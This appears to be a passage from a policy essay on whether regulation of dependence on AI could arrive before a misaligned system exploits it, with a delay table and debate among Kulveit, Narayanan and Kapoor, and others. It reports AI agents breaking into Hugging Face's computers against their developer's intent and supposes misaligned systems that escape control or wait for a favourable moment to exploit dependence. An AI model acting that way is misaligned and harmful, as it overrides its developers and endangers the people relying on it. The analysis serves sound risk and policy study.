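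The attack is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a misaligned system would give no sign of trouble until it was too late. Hundreds of agents did something their developer had not intended, an outside company noticed, and investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. Officials responded with formal questions from the EU's AI Office within weeks and with the White House accord within about two months.

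The incident is weaker evidence that officials would notice dependence. The agents broke into another company's computers, so both the wrong and the victim were obvious. No customer had become unable to manage without the agents, and OpenAI could stop the test. The accord that followed covers monitoring and audits of AI developers, and its main commitments do not limit how much customers may rely on a model.

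The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two earlier incidents that came to light only after the Hugging Face attack. One, in May, involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute warns that the EU's duty to report incidents has important gaps, and that regulators should interpret it in light of its purpose so that similar cases do not go unreported. American state laws may be no better at handling such cases.

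Warnings of this kind come from systems that did little or nothing to avoid being caught. They can persuade legislators that AI sometimes escapes control, which should help them notice that general problem sooner. But officials who wait for a similar incident to reveal dependence on AI may not learn of it until somebody tries to switch off a system and can't.

### Whether lawmakers would respond as usual

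The optimistic argument assumes that lawmakers will be about as able to respond as they were in the past. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. A state, for example, needs enough taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to cooperate. If AI systems do that work, people lose much of the influence that came with it.

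The nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits might also become less responsive. Companies that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence legislation and public opinion. On this account, dependence on AI would lengthen the regulatory lag by weakening the voters and institutions that would otherwise demand rules.

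The paper's own figures suggest that this process has not gone far. It reports that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. As long as that holds, governments have strong reasons to keep workers and consumers content. The mechanism is plausible at a later stage of dependence, so it matters most if lawmakers start late.

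Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail can cause a run that ruins it, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI itself has changed much. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

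This is a fair criticism, and it suggests one way rules could arrive early. But a backlash would not necessarily produce the right rule. People angry about lost jobs or harm to children might demand something else, much as Americans in the 1920s responded to road deaths with traffic laws rather than rules on car design. Jedlička also lists lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces at work, and both would make a limit on dependence harder to pass.

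The 2013 notes on regulatory lag were pessimistic even without assuming that institutions would weaken. If Western governments keep responding at the pace of political cycles, AI could advance for five years or more without meaningful political control, especially if it made no obvious mistakes. Even five years of gradual progress would then effectively be a "fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI capability), because governments would not have had time to respond.

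China and Italy both acted within months of ChatGPT's release, but their measures dealt mainly with content and personal data. If "meaningful control" includes a limit on dependence, most industries still have no such control four years after the release.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident about lawmakers. "We are not great at normal policymaking," they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They had not yet seen concrete action from the American federal government even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking and strengthen society's defences instead of taking emergency control of AI companies. But this is a recommendation, and the optimistic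 argument depends on predicting that governments will follow it.

AI might also change how fast governments can work. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, expect that faster scientific progress would worsen the pacing problem by giving officials more new technologies to deal with. They add that technology companies can pay experts much more than governments do. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could let governments issue new regulations almost instantly. An agency that used AI this way might make rules faster but become dependent on the technology it was supposed to regulate.

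### Whether the rules would reduce dependence

A rule can arrive on time without reducing dependence on AI, and good safety rules could even increase it. Most AI laws passed so far concern the safety of models, and a safer model is easier to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulation often helps a technology spread. They cite a US law from 2000 on electronic signatures, which promoted online commerce. Similarly, aviation businesses in the 1920s wanted federal rules because certificates would persuade the public to fly.

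A rule aimed at dependence itself would have to require, for example, a working alternative for each critical function. DORA moves in that direction by requiring exit plans, but it doesn't limit how heavily a bank can rely on a supplier. If the rule exempted systems already on the market, as the EU's amended AI Act does, it would not cover the organisations that adopted AI earliest and probably depend on it most.

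Competition makes voluntary restraint difficult. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. Paying people to maintain a skill that AI has replaced would be a similar burden. A binding rule could solve much of this problem by imposing the cost on every company at once. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, regulation ended races to cut corners on safety in steamboats, mining and meatpacking in this way. Such a rule would work less well against foreign competitors, or where a government fears a rival state will gain an advantage.

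Governments could also encourage a wider choice of AI suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more competition and more models that anyone can download, partly because a flaw in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. A customer with several suppliers can drop a misaligned model and use another for the same work. Switching would not help if the other models had the same flaw, and it would not preserve the ability to work without AI.

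### Adding up the delays

Even if dependence builds gradually, officials notice it and the rules work, the whole process has to fit into the time available. The condition is a sum:

time to notice + time to make the rule + transition period + time to restore alternatives < time until exploitation is possible

The time until rules arrive and the time until exploitation is possible, called the window, must be counted from the same date, such as the end of 2026. To show how hard it would be for rules to arrive within the window, the table applies the timetables of three earlier rules to a future limit on AI dependence. The fastest is that of China's chatbot measures, counted from ChatGPT's release. The next is that of DORA, counted from the European Banking Authority's recommendations on cloud outsourcing in December 2017. The slowest is that of the American airbag requirement, counted from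 the regulator's first notice in 1969.

Only the first three terms come from those cases, so the fourth, two years for restoring alternatives, is an assumption for illustration, as are the windows of 2, 5 and 15 years.

| | Fast (China's chatbot measures) | Middling (DORA) | Slow (airbags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 4½ months, to the draft rules | 1 year 4 months, to the formal call for a law | none, because the count starts with the regulator's notice |
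| Time to make the rule | 3 months | 3 years 8 months | 22 years 5 months |
| Transition period | 1 month | 2 years 1 month | 6 years 9 months |
| Time to restore alternatives (assumed) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| **Total** | **2 years 8½ months** | **9 years 1 month** | **31 years 2 months** |
| Window of 2 years | too late | too late | too late |
| Window of 5 years | in time | too late | too late |
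| Window of 15 years | in time | in time | too late |

The step that most affects the result differs between rules. For the fast rule, it is restoring alternatives, which takes about three-quarters of the total time. The rule would meet the two-year window if organisations could restore their alternatives within about 15 months, and would miss the five-year window only if they needed more than about four years and three months.

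Lawmaking takes the largest share of the time for the middling rule. Making the rule and the transition period together last five years and nine months, so the rule would miss the five-year window even if officials noticed the problem at once and organisations could restore their alternatives immediately. In the 15-year window, organisations would have almost eight years to restore them. The slow rule takes 22 years to make, longer than any of the windows, so it would be too late however quickly the other steps went.

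The sum overstates the delay in one respect, because organisations can start to rebuild their alternatives during the transition period. If they used the whole period to rebuild, the middling total would fall to seven years and one month and the fast total would fall by only about a month, but none of the nine results would change.

The estimate may also understate the delay because its terms are not independent. Each year of lawmaking could add to the time needed to restore alternatives. Restoring them in two years is more plausible for an organisation that has only recently handed over a function than for one whose experts retired long ago. Human expertise takes years to train and cannot be copied as software can. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills as soon as they believe that AI will replace them, which could be before it actually does. An organisation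 that has to keep its alternatives from the start has nothing to restore.

The choice of case matters more than the exact figures. China's regulator wrote its measures under existing laws, but in most industries no agency has clear power to limit dependence on AI. DORA is a closer precedent because it deals with dependence and needed new legislation. A legislature that treated the matter as urgent could beat DORA's timetable, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act in less than eight months. But that amendment changed an existing law, and much of it postponed duties.

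European finance has a head start because DORA already applies to banks that buy access to AI models, with both the rulemaking and the transition period complete. For those banks, the condition mostly depends on whether they could restore an alternative within the window. TSB took about eight months to recover from a planned change of computer systems, even without having to retrain people to do work that a machine had taken over.

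Governments with emergency powers could order a system withdrawn long before any of these rules would apply, but the order would not bring back the staff and software needed to replace the system.

### How long the window might be

Nobody knows which window is realistic. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself in a rapidly accelerating loop between 2027 and 2035, which is less than a year to almost nine years from the end of 2026. The project's forecasters think the loop would end with systems far more capable than people. If such a system were misaligned, it could probably exploit any dependence it found. A rule on DORA's timetable, with two years for restoring alternatives, would take full effect in early 2036, after the whole forecast range had passed.

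Narayanan and Kapoor reply that exploiting dependence requires both a capable AI system and somebody who depends on it. If important organisations take decades to adopt AI, the window for making rules stays open longer, however capable the models become. In their guide, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, an air traffic authority that keeps its old equipment does not become dependent on AI when a better model appears. On this view, a window of 15 years or more is reasonable for most of the economy, and a rule as slow as DORA could arrive in time.

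Slow adoption protects only against dangers that depend on organisations widely using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person who misuses AI to attack others does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The same is true of a misaligned system that breaks into computers, as the agents did at Hugging Face. The timing of such attacks depends little on how many firms use AI, and a rule on dependence would not be the main defence against them.

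Even if adoption is slow on average, a few AI developers, government departments or military commands could come to depend on AI many years before the typical hospital or factory. For them, the window for making rules might be closer to two years than to 15, and the average would give a false sense of security. A misaligned system might also wait for a favourable moment, so the absence of an attack would not show that the window was still open.

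Slow change early on may be a poor guide to what follows. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption in safety-critical work but argues that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to see beyond the period they describe. They reject the idea that self-improving AI would overcome the obstacles to adoption, but they concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.
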